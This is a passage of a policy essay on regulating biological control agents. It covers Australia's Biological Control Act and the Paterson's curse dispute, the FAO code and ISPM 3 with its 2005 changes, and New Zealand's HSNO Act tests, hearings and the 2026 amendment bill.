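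The solution was for each state to pass a matching law. The Act recognizes a state law that sets up an authority with similar powers, if the state's minister consents. If that authority approves an agent whose target has been declared, the federal minister must declare the agent too, but needn't repeat the whole procedure. The original version of the Act also required the same person to serve as the authority under every participating law. The federal minister was to choose that person each year and could choose a state minister.

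Over the following years, every state passed a law mirroring the Commonwealth Act, according to Cullen and colleagues. Whalan and Kaney report that New South Wales introduced its bill in November 1985, but that no state had enacted one when they wrote. They understood that some other states were drafting bills and that people who stood to lose from the legislation were lobbying against it.

### The inquiry into Paterson's curse

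The first inquiry under the Act continued the same dispute. The Industries Assistance Commission (1985), which then advised the national government on support for industries, completed its report on 30 September 1985.

Whalan and Kaney report from the draft that beekeepers and dryland graziers stood to lose about $1.8 million a year if the program went ahead, while agriculture as a whole could eventually gain up to $35 million a year, about 19 times the loss. Cullen and colleagues report a lower ratio of benefits to costs, 10.5 to 1, from the completed inquiry. A delay before the gains arrive would lower the ratio, but even 10.5 to 1 easily meets the requirement that losses be "significantly less" than gains.

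The minister declared the weed and its agents in 1985, before the unanimity rule, so no single state could have blocked the decision. Releases didn't resume until the late 1980s. The absence of state laws probably explains part of the delay, since a declaration for the ACT was of little use to a program that needed to release insects across southern Australia.

### Did the Act settle the objection or remove it?

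Whalan and Kaney's main criticism of nuisance law is that it focuses on the plaintiff's loss and lets courts give little weight to the wider public good. This is a strong argument against letting one landowner stop a program, because by the inquiry's draft figures, an injunction to prevent $1.8 million in annual losses could have cost other farmers up to $35 million a year.

This argument is much weaker against damages than against injunctions. Parliament could have barred injunctions and still required the government to compensate the people who lost, as governments usually do when they take land for a road. On the draft figures, full compensation would have taken only about 5 percent of the annual gain. Instead, the Act removes both remedies. Its test for a target resembles the Kaldor–Hicks criterion in economics, under which a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the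 losers and still be better off. Like that criterion, the Act doesn't require the winners to pay.

The Act allows for possible compensation. With the council's unanimous approval, the minister can direct a commission to consider whether anyone should receive assistance. Whalan and Kaney thought the minister might also be able to make approval conditional on such help, but they found that nobody had given much thought to how it would work or who would pay. The presiding commissioner in the *Echium* inquiry preferred to postpone the question until after the program had started, because it was uncertain whether the harm would be large enough to justify assistance.

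That was a reasonable view of the evidence, because nobody knew how well the insects would do, and a slow decline in the weed would give beekeepers time to find other sources of nectar. But postponement weakened the beekeepers' bargaining position, since they had an injunction before the declaration and could only rely on the government's goodwill after it. Cullen and colleagues' account of the dispute mentions no later payment.

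The Act's procedure is fairer than the lawsuit's. A court trying the nuisance case would have heard from four plaintiffs and CSIRO, whereas an inquiry under the Act can hear from every beekeeper and from the graziers whose animals were being poisoned, who had no part in the case. I think the procedure is a good way to decide whether a release should go ahead, but that it treats the people who lose by the release poorly.

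### What the insects have achieved

The leaf-mining moth had little impact. The most useful agent in the early years was a weevil, *Mogulones larvatus*, whose larvae attack the plant's crown, where the leaves meet the root. By 2001 scientists and state agencies had released the weevil about 1,000 times and confirmed that 400 of those releases had survived into later seasons. Nordblom and colleagues report that it was limiting the weed at two of the earliest sites and approaching control at many newer ones.

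Their much larger economic figures are projections from a model that extended the trends they had measured in how quickly the weevil spread and what share of plants it attacked. The program had cost $14 million by 2001. In the model, the annual benefit to grazing rose from almost nothing in 2000 to about $73 million by 2015. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the benefits up to 2015 came to 14 times the costs.

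The calculation counts only research spending as a cost, not lost honey. Including the honey would make little difference, since $1.8 million a year is small beside $73 million, even if inflation had doubled it. The gains depend heavily on rainfall. The weevil does best where the autumn rains begin in March. Where they begin in May, it removes at most 32 percent of the economic loss in the model, so Western Australia benefits comparatively little.

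In another respect, the model's estimate is conservative because it counts only the weevil's effect. Scientists had successfully released six insect species against the weed by 2001, and Nordblom and colleagues saw good reason to expect some of the others to help.

The same model can be used to estimate roughly what the dispute cost. Releases stopped for about eight years, and at a 5 percent discount rate, a delay that long reduces the present value of the benefits by about a third. The dispute also led to a public inquiry and a law for handling later disputes, but the law has rarely been used.

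### A law that agencies rarely use

Cullen and colleagues found only one other weed program, against blackberry, that had used the Act. They blame the complicated procedure and the high cost of a public inquiry. Whalan and Kaney cite a 1984 paper by Carne and Whitten, who worried that advertising and representation would be expensive for bodies such as CSIRO. No one has tested the Act in court, so the limits of its protection remain uncertain.

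The Act's text shows signs of neglect. In 1998 Parliament updated the section on target inquiries to refer to the Productivity Commission, but the matching section on agents still directs the minister to the Industries Assistance Commission, under a 1973 law.

Vertebrate pests are the main exception. Cullen and colleagues write that experts generally recommend using the Act for biological control of any vertebrate pest, and that governments used it to release rabbit hemorrhagic disease virus, often called rabbit calicivirus. This makes sense because a virus that kills rabbits or fish is likely to face more determined opposition than a weevil that eats a water weed. The recommendation would also cover the herpesvirus that Australian governments have considered releasing against carp.

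The original Act covered only "live organisms", so it was debatable whether viruses qualified. An amendment passed in 2016 explicitly added viruses and subviral agents, and took effect on 1 January 2017.

### The ordinary route to approval

Most programs against weeds now go through an administrative process without a declaration under the Act. The first step is to nominate a target weed, which the cabomba program did before CSIRO applied to release its weevil. The people proposing the program must consult everyone likely to have an interest in the plant and assess how serious any conflict is. They then submit the nomination to a subcommittee of the National Biosecurity Committee, a body of government officials, and the subcommittee decides whether to support it.

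Support at this stage has no legal force. The agent still needs the same two approvals as the cabomba weevil, one under the Biosecurity Act and one under the EPBC Act. According to Cullen and colleagues, approving a release application takes two years on average.

None of these approvals provides the 1984 Act's protection from lawsuits. The legal weakness that alarmed CSIRO in 1980 therefore still exists for nearly every weed agent released in Australia, and a landowner could in principle bring a nuisance claim over one. However, officials now try to find opponents before anyone chooses an insect.

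The nomination process can usually resolve minor conflicts. If the objections are more serious, the proposers may decide not to nominate the weed or may withdraw the nomination, with or without recommending that the Biological Control Act be used instead. People who value a weed may thus have more influence in this process than under the Act, which lets a minister overrule them if their losses are small enough. Farmers who want the weed gone are in a weaker position, because a program can end at this stage without the public inquiry that the Act would have allowed.

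## From the FAO code of conduct to the international standard ISPM 3

After the Paterson's curse lawsuit, Australia added a law to its existing quarantine and wildlife rules. Some other countries that wanted biological control agents had no law on importing them. FAO wrote its 1995 code of conduct particularly for countries with inadequate legislation or none. These governments could use the code as guidance when deciding on permits, or pass a law in line with it.

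Kairo, Cock and Quinlan, who assessed the code's early use, write that countries new to biological control had little guidance before the code, and none with international authority. Concern about side effects had also widened from economically important species, such as honey bees and silk moths, to native species in general.

An expert group produced the first recorded draft of the code in September 1991. Member countries commented on it in 1993, a committee revised it twice, and the FAO Conference endorsed it in November 1995. Kairo and colleagues say the work took six years, so it probably began before that first draft. The code became the third International Standard for Phytosanitary (plant-health) Measures, or ISPM 3. These standards belong to the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with more than 180 parties. The treaty's governing body adopted a revised text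 in April 2005. The IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017) is that text with small later corrections.

### Legal force and trade law

The treaty binds the countries that join it, but ISPM 3 consists of guidelines. Most of its duties are worded with "should", "may" or "is encouraged to", and an introductory passage states that the standard doesn't alter anyone's obligations under the treaty. The treaty confirms that each country has sovereign authority to keep out pests and, separately, biological control agents "claimed to be beneficial".

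Plant-health standards get most of their practical force from trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, animal health and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, recognizes the IPPC's standards as the international benchmark. It presumes that an import restriction is lawful if it conforms to the relevant standard, and it requires governments that want stricter protection to have a scientific justification.

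ISPM 3 also requires a technical justification, such as a risk analysis, both for regulating a pest and for the strength of the measures. According to the IPPC (2026), its standards committee restated this principle in November 2025 while discussing a different standard.

An importer therefore has to give the authority evidence about an agent, but a government that refuses the agent may also have to justify its refusal to a trading partner. A trading partner is more likely to challenge a refusal when the agent is a mass-reared insect that a company sells every year than when it is a weed agent that a public institute wants to release once.

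Trade law is also one-sided, because it lets exporting countries challenge a neighbor's excessive import restrictions but lets no one challenge a neighbor's careless release of an insect.

### Duties before import, at import and after release

Both versions of ISPM 3 divide the work among a government authority, the importer and the exporter. The authority is usually the national plant protection organization, the office that inspects imported plants.

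Before import, the importer submits a dossier. The authority evaluates it and sets conditions, which can cover the agent's source, its packaging, its point of entry and the facility that will hold it. A country without a secure quarantine station can send the shipment through one in another country. The exporter must meet the authority's conditions and pack the organisms to prevent escape. Under the 1995 code, exporters should also ship organisms without their hosts where possible, or in a dormant stage, and send advance notice of the route.

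Shipments normally go to quarantine on arrival. Both texts recommend rearing at least one generation there, especially if the organisms came from the wild. This helps staff confirm the species and remove any diseases and parasites. An authority may allow direct release if the importer has met the conditions and supplied the documents.

The 2005 text allows newly collected organisms into quarantine without a confirmed identity or host range, because researchers may need to import an insect to find out its host range. The importer must describe the research, the building, the staff and the plan for responding to an escape. If a full risk analysis is necessary, it can wait until the researchers have their results, but it must be done before release.

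After release, the authority should keep records for tracing the organisms and consider emergency action if something goes wrong. Under the 1995 code, importers were also expected to report problems, help correct them and consider publishing the results. They were to share safety information in an exchange that was "free and frank" and "not subject to commercial confidentiality". The 2005 text has no corresponding section for importers.

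### What the importer must show

Under the 1995 code, the dossier for a first release should contain:

- the identity, origin, distribution and importance of the target, and its known natural enemies;
- the identity, origin, biology and distribution of the agent, and its effects where it already lives;
- an analysis of its host specificity and of the risks to non-target species and the wider environment;
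- a report of laboratory tests, field observations or other data on its known or probable host range;
- its own natural enemies and contaminants, and how to remove them;
- the risks to people who handle it, and to human and animal health after release;
- emergency procedures in case it behaves unexpectedly.

The 2005 list is similar but less demanding on the most important item. It calls for "available information on host specificity", in particular a list of confirmed hosts. An importer could take such a list from published work without running a new test, although the authority can ask for more. One useful addition is that information on the target may now include benefits and conflicting interests, so a dossier on Paterson's curse could cover the beekeepers.

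The 1995 code and the 2005 standard both require the importer to supply the evidence. Under the code, the importer also analyzed the risks and the authority critically assessed the result, whereas the standard makes the authority responsible for the risk analysis. This change is a sensible safeguard against an importer's optimism only where the authority has staff who can do the analysis, because otherwise the importer may be the only party that understands the evidence.

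Neither the FAO code nor ISPM 3 sets a standard of proof. The authority compares the risk with the level its country accepts, so two governments could read the same dossier, follow ISPM 3 and reach opposite decisions.

### The clauses that changed in 2005

| Matter | 1995 code | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring countries | The authority should consult those in the same ecological area and resolve conflicts of interest | The authority is "encouraged to communicate" releases that may affect them |
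| Monitoring | The authority should encourage it | The authority may do it |
| Emergency plans | The importer should describe them | The authority is responsible for them, and the importer is encouraged to supply existing plans |
| Genetically engineered organisms | The code could apply if required | Outside the scope |

The 2005 text weakened the clause on neighboring countries the most. Under section 3.1.12 of the 1995 code, the authority should consult them before import, when a project is still easy to change. Section 7 of the 2005 text suggests telling them before release. By then the researchers may have spent years on tests, and the neighbors can do little more than prepare. The 2005 text also drops the aim of resolving conflicts between countries. Under a more general clause, authorities should communicate and, where appropriate, coordinate with their foreign counterparts on risks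 and releases, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

The 1995 clause applied only to neighbors within an "ecoarea", meaning an area with similar plants, animals and climate. A country with similar plants still had to be a neighbor, so the clause might not have covered Mexico in the case of the cactus moth on Nevis. The 2005 wording drops the ecological limit but keeps the word "neighbouring", so it might not cover Mexico either.

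Neither the code nor the 2005 text requires monitoring. Section 7.1.3 of the code called for the authority to encourage monitoring, presumably by the importer or by scientists. Section 7.3 of the 2005 text permits the authority to monitor and, as necessary, respond, so a regulator who wants to skip monitoring can rely on that section. The outline at the front of the 2005 text still recommends that authorities encourage monitoring, so the document is inconsistent.

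The change to emergency plans has a stronger rationale. A company may close and a research project may end, but the authority will probably still exist when a problem appears. Once an insect has spread across a country, however, a plan may offer little beyond warning people and protecting the most valuable plants. The authority would have to consider permanence directly if it had to decide, before approving a permanent release, whether any plan could work, but neither text includes this step.

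### Treating the agent as a potential pest

Most of the 2005 text is based on the premise that an agent may itself be a pest. The authority therefore applies pest risk analysis, the same procedure it would use for a beetle found in imported timber. The 1995 code also called for such procedures, but the revision made them central and tied them to ISPM 11, the standard for analyzing quarantine pests. A quarantine pest is, roughly, a harmful organism that a country either doesn't have or is trying to contain.

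The advantage is that plant-health officials already know the method. They estimate how likely an organism is to enter, establish and spread, and how much damage would follow. For a timber beetle, a low likelihood at any step reduces the risk, so a beetle that would probably die in the cold is less of a threat. A classical agent is meant to enter, establish and spread, so its assessment depends almost entirely on the estimate of damage. The method also has no obvious place for the benefits, which are the reason for considering the release.

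It fits agents that eat plants better than agents that eat insects. A parasitic wasp can't harm a plant directly, though it might do so indirectly by killing pollinators. The 2005 text covers such indirect effects and adds that countries should consider effects on non-target invertebrates. If a risk doesn't involve plants, the plant-health office may need to refer it to another authority, which may not exist in some countries.

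The 2005 text also excludes three subjects:

- **Living modified organisms.** The authors of the 1995 code had left open its use for genetically engineered organisms.
- **Registration of biopesticides.** Live agents sold as commercial products stay within the standard, but the approval of a pesticide for sale does not.
- **Microbes against vertebrate pests.** Australia's rabbit virus and the proposed carp virus fall outside the standard for this reason, although viruses of this kind are among the most contentious agents.

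### How many countries use it

Kairo and colleagues looked at 104 introductions made after 1996 in 42 countries or territories. They found dossiers or environmental assessments for at least 75, or 72 percent. Five had none, and for 22 the team couldn't establish what had happened. (These figures add up to 102, and the summary doesn't explain the other two.)

They also sent a questionnaire to 25 developing countries without a long history of running their own projects, and 17 replied. Of these, 82 percent knew of the code and 76 percent followed it at least in part. Most countries rated knowledge of the code as poor outside the office that answered, both among the relevant agencies and among other interested people. Asked about the code's effect, 46 percent said it had made introductions more rigorous and 27 percent said it had made them slower. Another 20 percent said it had made them easier,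 perhaps because officials finally had a procedure to follow.

These results show that many countries prepared dossiers, but not that they did so because of the code. Some already had their own procedures. The eight countries that didn't reply may have used the code less than those that did.

The findings on capacity are more worrying. Lack of technical capacity was the most common constraint, named by 41 percent, and 47 percent had no quarantine facilities. Many countries had nobody competent to review a dossier. The dossiers generally contained little on what to do if a release went wrong, and many releases had no adequate follow-up because money was short. Governments seldom agree to duties they can't afford, so the lack of money may help explain the softer monitoring clause of 2005.

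The survey predates the 2005 text. The IPPC's *Draft Specification for ISPM* (2026), a plan for the next revision, describes application of the standard as inconsistent. Many countries require a certificate from a government vet for insects and other invertebrates, either instead of or as well as the plant-health certificate. They do so even though the World Organisation for Animal Health has said that its standards cover only bees and insects that carry animal diseases. A researcher may therefore need a veterinary certificate for a weevil that eats a water weed.

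### Benefit-sharing and the supply of agents

ISPM 3 mainly protects the country that receives an agent. The Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) recognizes each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources, which gives the supplying country some protection too. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in effect since 2014, implements that principle by letting a country require researchers to get its consent and agree on how to share any benefits before they study the genetic or biochemical makeup of its organisms. ISPM 3 is older than the protocol and only notes that the convention may apply.

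For biological control, the protocol can add a second permission, which researchers need when they begin surveying, before they know which species will be useful or whether any will. A search that involves collections in more than one country and repeated shipments, like the one for the cabomba weevil, could need several agreements. It is also debatable whether feeding tests count as research on an insect's genetic or biochemical makeup, so the answer can depend on each supplier's national law.

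Classical agents often generate little money to share, because the farmers who benefit from them don't pay for them. Joint research, training and reference specimens are more realistic benefits to offer. The protocol allows for this, since it calls for simpler access for non-commercial research and attention to the needs of food and agriculture. Countries also have a practical reason to be generous, because a country that supplies one agent may later need another from abroad.

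The size of the protocol's effect on exchange is uncertain because delays in issuing release permits are recorded, but surveys that researchers abandon for lack of access may never appear in any regulator's files.

### The 2025 posting and the next revision

The publication date of 28 July 2025 on the web page for the IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2025) probably doesn't mark a new edition. Many other standards have the same date on the IPPC's *Adopted Standards (ISPMs)* page, and in a list of standards from March 2026, the IPPC (2026) still dates the last revision of ISPM 3 to 2005. The IPPC's *List of Proposed or Approved Ink Amendments for ISPMs* (2026), which records minor corrections, has entries specific to ISPM 3 only for 2010 and 2017. The 2017 correction replaced "quarantine facility" with "quarantine station".

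A revision of ISPM 3 has begun. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, which has its own decision scheme for agents, proposed it, and the standards committee gave it top priority (IPPC, 2026). The treaty's governing body added it to the work program in March 2026. The IPPC then opened the draft specification to comment from July to the end of September (*Current consultation on draft specifications for ISPMs*, 2026).

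The specification only sets the tasks for a group of five to seven experts who will write the new text. They are to consider whether the quarantine-pest concept suits agents and whether deliberate import calls for an additional assessment. They are also to specify what importers must document about establishment, spread, indirect effects, benefits and uncertainty. The scope would include risks to biodiversity as well as pest risk, but exclude agents meant for purposes other than plant health.

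None of the listed tasks specifically covers neighboring countries or monitoring after release. The experts could still address both, since they have to set out communication requirements and describe the authorities' responsibilities. The last revision was adopted five years after it was added to the work program, so the 2005 clauses may well stay in force into the 2030s.

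## New Zealand's law on new organisms: the tests, the hearings and the 2026 bill

ISPM 3 leaves each government to decide how much risk it will accept from a biological control agent. New Zealand does so through the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 (HSNO). Under the Act, officials must refuse an organism that is likely to do certain kinds of harm, whatever its benefits. Anyone who comments on a release application can also require a public hearing. A government bill of May 2026 would keep the main tests but remove that right.

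### Every new species needs approval

Under the Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* (1996, April 2025 version), any species that was not in New Zealand immediately before 29 July 1998, when the Act's rules on organisms took effect, is a "new organism". Nobody may import or release one without approval, normally from the Environmental Protection Authority (EPA). The government doesn't have to show that a species is dangerous before the ban applies, so the burden of proof starts with whoever wants to release it.

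Species that New Zealand has eradicated count as new, as do genetically modified organisms, which are the subject of a separate Gene Technology Bill. Species that someone brought in illegally before 1998 also count as new. Parliament made one exception, for rabbit calicivirus, which Australia released under its 1984 Act.

The law also allows organisms to be taken out of the regime when nobody is trying to remove them from the country. In the Ministry for the Environment's cabinet paper *Reclassifying two organisms as not new*, the minister proposed this for two species. Both had formed self-sustaining populations that nobody was trying to manage or eradicate.

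### Harms that force a refusal

Section 36 of the Act sets minimum standards. The EPA must decline an application if the organism is likely to cause any of these:

- significant displacement of a native species within its natural habitat;
- significant deterioration of natural habitats;
- significant harm to human health and safety;
- significant harm to New Zealand's inherent genetic diversity.

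It must also decline an organism that is likely to cause disease or be parasitic, unless that is the purpose of the release. Without this exception, the section would rule out much biological control. In 2016, for example, Horticulture New Zealand wanted to release a parasitic wasp, *Tamarixia triozae*, against an insect that attacks tomatoes and potatoes (AgroPages, 2016).

No benefit can make up for failing a minimum standard. Australia's Biological Control Act lets a minister accept an agent that does significant harm if the weed would do far more. New Zealand's EPA can't approve an agent on that basis if it is likely to cause significant displacement of a native species in its habitat. If New Zealand had native prickly pears, an agent likely to significantly displace them would fail, however much farmland it cleared of weeds.

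The strictness of section 36 depends on the meaning of "likely" and "significant", and the Act's general list of definitions includes neither word. If "likely" means more probable than not, an agent with a 5 percent chance of wiping out a native plant would pass section 36, and that risk would count only when the regulator weighs benefits against harms.

### Weighing benefits against harms

An organism that meets the minimum standards still has to pass section 38, which lets the EPA approve a release only if the positive effects outweigh the adverse ones. The Act's definition of effects includes potential, permanent and cumulative ones. Its definition of the environment includes people and their economic conditions, so a beekeeper's lost nectar would count as an adverse effect.

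Unlike the Australian test, this one isn't biased toward leaving the pest alone. The program with gains of 35 and losses of 30, which an Australian minister could refuse, would pass in New Zealand. On paper, New Zealand's law protects native plants more strongly than Australia's does, but protects beekeepers less.

Scoop's *EPA seeks submissions on agents to control tutsan* shows how the distinction matters for a weed with both native and introduced relatives. Landcare Research, which did the host-range tests, found that the proposed agents were unlikely to put native plants at significant risk. The application accepted that they might cause incidental damage to some of the 14 other introduced species in tutsan's genus, *Hypericum*, in New Zealand. Damage to a garden plant doesn't displace a native species, so the EPA would normally consider it only when weighing the agents' benefits against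 their harms.

New Zealand also has no separate step for declaring a target. People who value a weed make their case in the same proceeding as people who fear for native plants. This is late to object to targeting the weed, an issue that would be settled first under the Australian Act.

### Permanence and uncertainty

Unlike the Australian Act, section 37 deals directly with permanence. Before deciding on a full release, the EPA must have regard to whether the organism could establish an "undesirable self-sustaining population" and how easily people could eradicate that population.

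The word "undesirable" is awkward for classical biological control, because a self-sustaining population is the purpose of the release. A more sensible reading of section 37 is that the EPA should consider how hard the agent would be to remove if it proved harmful, although an applicant could argue that the section hardly applies. Nearly every classical agent would be close to impossible to remove once it had spread. Section 37 is therefore a good reason to demand stronger evidence for classical agents as a group, but it does little to help the EPA distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one.

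Section 7 requires decision makers to take into account the need for caution where there is scientific and technical uncertainty about adverse effects, but it does not require them to refuse an application because of that uncertainty. A separate clause lets the EPA decline an application if it has too little information to assess the harm. Section 38 does not stop the applicant from running the missing test and applying again.

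That clause resembles the "test first" option in the earlier calculation, but it covers only harms that the EPA can't assess. In the calculation, the regulator already knew the odds, and releasing at once still looked worthwhile. An EPA committee in that position would have to rely on sections 7 and 37 to justify waiting, and neither gives it a formula.

More detailed guidance has to come from a methodology that the government sets by order. It must cover monetary and non-monetary costs and benefits, and the EPA has to apply it consistently. The public can comment while the EPA is drafting it. Once the methodology is set, nobody can challenge a decision on the ground that it is inadequate, so an objector who thinks it gives permanence too little weight has to persuade the government to change it.

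### A full release carries no controls

If the EPA grants a full approval, it must do so "without controls", which means it can't limit how many insects people release or where, or require anyone to monitor the results. Once the EPA has approved the release, the species is no longer a new organism. Other people may then release it without a new HSNO approval, although biosecurity rules still apply.

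The Act's ban on all controls has some logic, because limits on an agent's spread would seldom work. A rule that keeps a weevil within one district is useless once the weevil can fly out. But the ban also rules out mandatory monitoring, which would be useful even when an agent can't be recalled. Monitoring can show whether the tests predicted the agent's behavior, which would improve the next decision.

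It also does not allow full releases to be reassessed. Under section 62, anyone may ask the EPA to reconsider a hazardous substance, an organism in containment or a conditional release. The EPA can therefore reopen the approval of a pesticide in light of new evidence, but not the approval of a fully released insect. Reassessment couldn't remove insects already in the field, but it could stop people from taking them to districts they had not yet reached.

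Anyone can use a full approval, so the applicant pays for evidence that also benefits others. A single grower has little reason to do that. Horticulture New Zealand applied for the wasp on behalf of several growers' groups, and Landcare Research often does the work for agents that control weeds.

An approval lapses after five years if nobody has released the organism, though the EPA can extend it once, by up to five more years. People who release an organism within five years of approval must notify the EPA within a month, unless the EPA waives the requirement. A lapse might explain Landcare Research's *Application to release the Chilean needle grass rust*, a new application for a fungus that the EPA had already approved. The institute identified no further risks, costs or benefits.

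### Rapid assessment and conditional release

A rapid assessment takes up to 10 working days and involves no public notice. To approve an import this way, the EPA must be satisfied that it is "highly improbable" that the organism could form a self-sustaining population anywhere in New Zealand, taking into account how easy eradication would be. It must also be satisfied that the organism is equally unlikely to reduce a valued species, damage natural habitats or be a parasite.

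A classical agent can't meet this test, because its supporters intend it to establish. The test would better suit a tropical predator that eats pests in a heated greenhouse and dies outdoors. Section 36 requires the EPA to refuse a full release if serious harm is likely, whereas this test allows approval only if harm is very unlikely.

Parliament added conditional release in 2003, which lets the EPA restrict where and how people use the organism, limit its spread, and require monitoring and emergency plans. The EPA must find that the organism is likely to meet the minimum standards under those controls and that its benefits outweigh its harms. A rapid version is available for organisms that would pass the "highly improbable" test with the controls in place.

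| | Rapid assessment without controls | Conditional release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the organism be expected to establish? | No | Yes, unless the applicant uses the rapid version | Yes |
| Public notice | No | Yes, unless the EPA approves it rapidly | Yes |
| Controls | No | Yes | No |
| Can the EPA reassess it later? | No | Yes | No |

A conditional approval normally expires within five years. Unless the EPA has granted another approval by then, the Act requires disposal, which it defines as making the organism biologically inactive or exporting it. That may be practical for a plant in a fenced plot, but not for an insect that has spread across a river system.

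Conditional release can therefore be misleading for a classical agent. If the agent establishes during the conditional period, refusing full approval at the end won't remove it, so the first decision is effectively final. The route works better when the controls confine the organism, for example because the applicant releases only one sex or a strain that can't survive the winter.

### From draft to decision

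Applicants usually start by working with an EPA adviser, who reviews drafts until the application is ready. In its applications, Landcare Research includes what it knows about the weed and the agent, a risk assessment, a cost-benefit analysis and evidence of adequate consultation. The Act requires applicants to describe "all the possible adverse effects" on the environment and to report what certain overseas regulators have concluded about the organism. Applicants must also identify any inseparable organisms, such as a microbe that lives inside an insect agent.

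Once the EPA formally receives the application, it has 10 working days to publish a notice. People then have 30 working days to send submissions. Any hearing must start within another 30 working days, and the EPA must announce its decision within 30 working days of the end of the hearing. These limits, which the EPA can extend, add up to 100 working days, or about five months, plus the hearing itself.

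New Zealand starts counting time only once the drafts are finished, which accounts for some of the gap with Australia's average of two years for a weed agent. It also counts in working days, which under the Act exclude public holidays and the period from 20 December to 15 January. The EPA took submissions on the tutsan agents from 1 December 2015 to 10 February 2016, which was more than ten weeks but exactly 30 working days.

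The EPA must notify the Department of Conservation and give particular regard to its submissions, which gives native species an official advocate. The EPA must also take account of the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's founding agreement with Māori. EPA staff then evaluate the application and the submissions and make recommendations to an independent decision-making committee, whose members must between them have expertise in the subject.

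The environment minister can't direct the EPA's decision but can take it over if the application would have significant effects of certain kinds or is outside the EPA's expertise. The minister has 30 working days from the public notice to take over the decision. The EPA still holds a public inquiry and reports before the minister decides.

For a release from containment, the minister may also specify what counts as "significant" under section 36. A minister could use this power to weaken the minimum standards for a release they wanted or tighten them for one they opposed.

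### One person can require a hearing

Anyone may send a written submission on a release application. Submitters must give their reasons, but they don't have to own land nearby or show that they would lose money. The EPA must hold a hearing if any submitter asks to be heard and doesn't withdraw the request, if the applicant asks for a hearing, or if the EPA decides that one is necessary.

The hearing is public, and the committee has some of the powers of a commission of inquiry. The applicant and the submitters who asked to be heard may speak and call evidence. The committee decides whether they may cross-examine each other or only its members may ask questions. An expert may therefore have to defend a written report in front of opponents.

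This right to take part is much stronger than the one in Australia's 1984 Act, under which the council of ministers must agree unanimously before an inquiry can take place. Objectors have no veto, however, and the committee can approve a release the day after hearing them.

The same right can be wasteful, because a single person with nothing to add to a written submission can make the EPA arrange a hearing, and the applicant must prepare for it. The process also depends on somebody noticing the application, and a hearing on an obscure mite may attract nobody who knows enough to challenge the tests.

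### What a refusal turns on

The EPA sometimes refuses applications. *EPA denies tomato growers' request to import new biocontrol agent* (Flores, 2014) reports that a committee turned down a request to import an agent against greenhouse whitefly, the most common pest in the country's tomato greenhouses.

Agents of this kind can't pass a rapid assessment if they can survive outdoors, and a full approval can't confine them to greenhouses. Growers who seek full approval must therefore justify introducing the species to the whole country, although most of the benefit would go to greenhouse crops. A conditional release would let the EPA impose controls, but those controls would have to stop a small insect from escaping the greenhouse.

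A 2019 refusal shows more of a committee's reasoning, although the organism was not a biological control agent. The company Symborg wanted to sell a fungus that lives with plant roots and is supposed to improve crop growth. After a public hearing in Wellington on 10 May, the EPA announced its refusal on 20 June, 28 working days later. *EPA declines application to import fungus* (Environmental Protection Authority, 2019) gives the potential for adverse environmental effects as the reason.

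The committee also doubted the benefits. AgScience reports that there was no evidence that introducing the fungus had reduced fertilizer use anywhere, so the committee could not count on that benefit. Under section 38, an application can therefore fail without proof that the organism is harmful, because even a moderate risk can outweigh speculative benefits.

When assessing weed agents, a committee should multiply the expected benefit by the chance of success rather than apply this reasoning mechanically. Only about a third of Australia's weed agents gave even partial control, so few applicants could prove that an agent would work. The committee should also consider that many agents that fail never establish, and so have little chance to do lasting harm.

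### The government's case for the 2026 bill

The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill follows the Ministry for Regulation's 2024 review of farm and garden products. Announcing the bill, Environment Minister Nicola Grigg said the review had found that the current system manages risks effectively but is too slow and complex and adds unnecessary costs. She argued that the changes would put New Zealand businesses on an equal footing with overseas competitors without weakening protection for people or the environment.

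That claim is largely right about the tests for a full release, because the bill's explanatory note describes only clarifications to sections 36 and 37. The bill would let the EPA rely more on overseas assessments, but only for hazardous substances. Organisms need different treatment because an agent that is safe in one country may be harmful in another, as with the cactus moth.

The government's case is strongest for commercial products that never establish. A company that sells a greenhouse insect every year loses sales when approval is delayed, and it can stop supplying the insect if problems appear. For a permanent release, the changes to public participation need a separate justification.

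### Fewer automatic notices and hearings

At present, the EPA must publish every release application that it doesn't approve through a rapid assessment. Under the bill, it would have to publish an application only if it thought significant public interest was likely. If it didn't publish the application, it would still have to consult affected people when it expected significant effects or lacked expertise.

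Under the bill, the EPA would hold a hearing only if it had publicly notified the application or consulted on it, and thought a hearing would be likely to help it decide. A submitter could still ask for a hearing but could no longer require one. The EPA could also delegate to its chief executive decisions on applications it had not publicly notified, so an agent could gain approval without a public notice or a committee.

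The change would avoid hearings at which nobody has anything new to say. The objection is that public interest is a poor measure of how much a release matters. The people most likely to spot a gap in a test list may be a handful of botanists, and they can't respond to an application they haven't heard about. The EPA would also have to judge whether a hearing would help before hearing the evidence.

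It would be better if Parliament let the EPA skip the notice for organisms that can't establish and kept it for those meant to establish permanently. This would preserve most of the savings on commercial products, and the public would still learn of releases that can't be reversed.

The bill would also move the time limits from the Act into regulations. The government could then shorten the 30 working days for submissions without new legislation.

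### From conditional to full release

Someone with a conditional approval can already apply for a full one, but the EPA treats this as an ordinary release application. The bill would add a simpler route. The EPA would set criteria in a published notice and could lift all the controls immediately if the organism met them.

Conditional release could be a good way to learn from a small release before allowing a large one, if the criteria require evidence from the field. An agent that spreads by itself, however, would still need full scrutiny before its conditional release.

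The bill would also remove the automatic duty to dispose of an organism when its conditional approval expires. Instead, the EPA would use the controls to decide on disposal case by case. This is more realistic for an organism that has established, but it makes it easier to use conditional release for agents that nobody could retrieve.

Both kinds of approval could receive up to three extensions of five years each. If the initial period for a full release stays at five years, an approval could go unused for 20 years. The species would still be legal to release, even if botanists had since found a close relative of the weed that nobody had tested.

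The Act already requires full releases to be reported within a month. The bill would put the EPA's register online and add an entry showing whether the EPA had received the report or waived the requirement. This would modestly help researchers who later want to trace an insect. The explanatory note lists no new duty to monitor a full release and no power to reassess one.

The bill could also help with pests that haven't arrived yet. The Act already lets the EPA approve an organism in advance for use in a foreseeable emergency. The bill would extend this to the arrival of an unwanted organism, although the head of the biosecurity ministry would first have to declare the release necessary. Scientists could then finish their host-specificity tests before an outbreak, when a delay does much less harm.

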